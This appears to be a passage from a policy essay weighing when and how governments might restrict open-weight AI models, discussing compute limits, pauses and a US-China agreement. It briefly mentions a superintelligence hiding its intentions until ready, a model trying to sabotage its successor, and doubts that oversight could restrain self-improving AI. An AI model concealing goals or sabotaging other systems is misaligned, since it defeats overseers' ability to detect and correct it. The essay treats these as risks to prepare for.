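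Liability for hosting companies would reach further, because most small users can't afford the chips for a large model and rely on hosts. Interconnects quotes an Axios report that the White House considered letting US companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed security and accepted liability for breaches. Lambert objects that such restrictions leave Americans with closed models that refuse security work, while attackers elsewhere use strong Chinese ones. He has a good point about hacking, since Hugging Face needed an open model to investigate an attack. His objection is weaker for large research programmes, because few defenders need one in an emergency.

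### When to restrict open weights

Scott Alexander would wait for a serious incident before trying to restrict open models over misuse. He argues in Astral Codex Ten that the public dislikes preparing for disasters but reacts strongly after the first one, so campaigners should demand action in advance only when acting after the first disaster would be too late. He thinks they can wait on crime committed with open models, because fighting a strong coalition now would use up their influence and fail, while a few expensive hacks would bring about a ban anyway. He would not wait to act against an AI takeover, because a hostile superintelligence would hide its intentions until it was ready.

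By Alexander's own test, research-capable weights belong with biological weapons, where the first clear incident could come too late for a ban to help. He could answer that hackers using weaker open models will provoke a ban before open models can do research. That is possible, but people would have to know that an open model was responsible, and victims often can't tell which model attacked them. If Todd's extrapolation is right and research is close to fully automated by the end of 2027, open weights could follow around the middle of 2028. A warning incident would have to happen, and governments would have to act on it, within about a year and a half.

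Lambert thinks strict rules would only slightly delay the inevitable, because open models will cross every important threshold eventually "and regardless of legality". But delay is the purpose of pacing, and Lambert himself wants closed models to stay several months ahead. He also accepts that an open model alone at the frontier would pose serious risks. With a public lag of four months, a rule that held back research-capable weights for another four would double the buffer he values. His stronger argument is that people might stop preparing once they had a rule. Glasswing somewhat supports this worry, because most of the flaws it found early went unfixed even without such a rule.

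The case for acting beforehand is that releasing weights is irreversible. If a government holds back weights that turn out to be safe, the developer can still publish them later, but nobody can recall dangerous weights once they are public. Fist and colleagues similarly argue that openly releasing a model with the hacking ability of Claude Mythos would permanently give that ability to anyone who could pay for the compute. Few people conclude that governments should ban open models now. Even Anthropic, which believes that open weights potentially carry more risk than closed models, has said that it never advocated a ban.

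Opponents of a ban can reply that it would do harm too. Nobody can yet reliably tell which models are research-capable, so officials might block useful ones for years, and outsiders would lose a check on the closed labs and much safety research. An American ban also wouldn't stop Chinese releases. Anthropic adds that the most dangerous model may be one that China trains in secret and gives only to its military and security services, which no rule about publication would prevent.

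These are good reasons not to ban today's open models. They are less persuasive against a narrow rule that governments prepare now and apply only to models that may be able to do most of a lab's research. If a delay turned out to be a mistake, the public would go without one model for some months, and developers could still publish all less capable models.

### Designs that could still work after publication

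The strongest design is an agreement that covers both research and releases and is in place before research-capable weights are public. It would need China and the United States, where almost all the developers near the frontier are. Fist and colleagues recommend that the two governments use their existing talks on AI to write joint guidelines and prepare ways to check compliance. China's draft controls already let Beijing refuse a licence, so the two governments still need to agree on when that power should be used.

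Once the weights are public, the leading labs could still pause briefly for a fixed purpose, such as finding out why a model had tried to sabotage its successor. Seven to nine months might be enough for that. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute supports buying time but doubts that security measures and oversight could restrain AI that improves itself. If he is right, a pause of that length would not be enough, because it is unclear how long solving that problem would take.

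A limit on loss that applied only to the leading labs would fail soonest, because people with the public weights could improve the model through reinforcement learning. The if-then plan would hold up better if its thresholds applied to anyone with enough chips who did dangerous research, not only to the companies that now lead. Compute controls and a ban on releasing stronger models could together keep most large programmes within an agreed speed while small ones continued.

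Better defences don't depend on anyone agreeing to slow down. Fist and colleagues note that such defences could also raise the level of risk at which pacing becomes necessary. Their proposals include using AI to rewrite insecure open-source code in a safer programming language, monitoring sewage and travellers for new pathogens, and stockpiling respirators. These would all help whether the danger came from a closed lab or from someone with a downloaded model, but several would take years.

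Compute controls would also need regular tightening. If better algorithms keep doubling what a chip can achieve every eight months, then two years from now 400 H100s could do what takes 3,200 today. Regulators would have to cut a 400-chip limit to 50 to hold research at the same level, and automated research could make them do it sooner.
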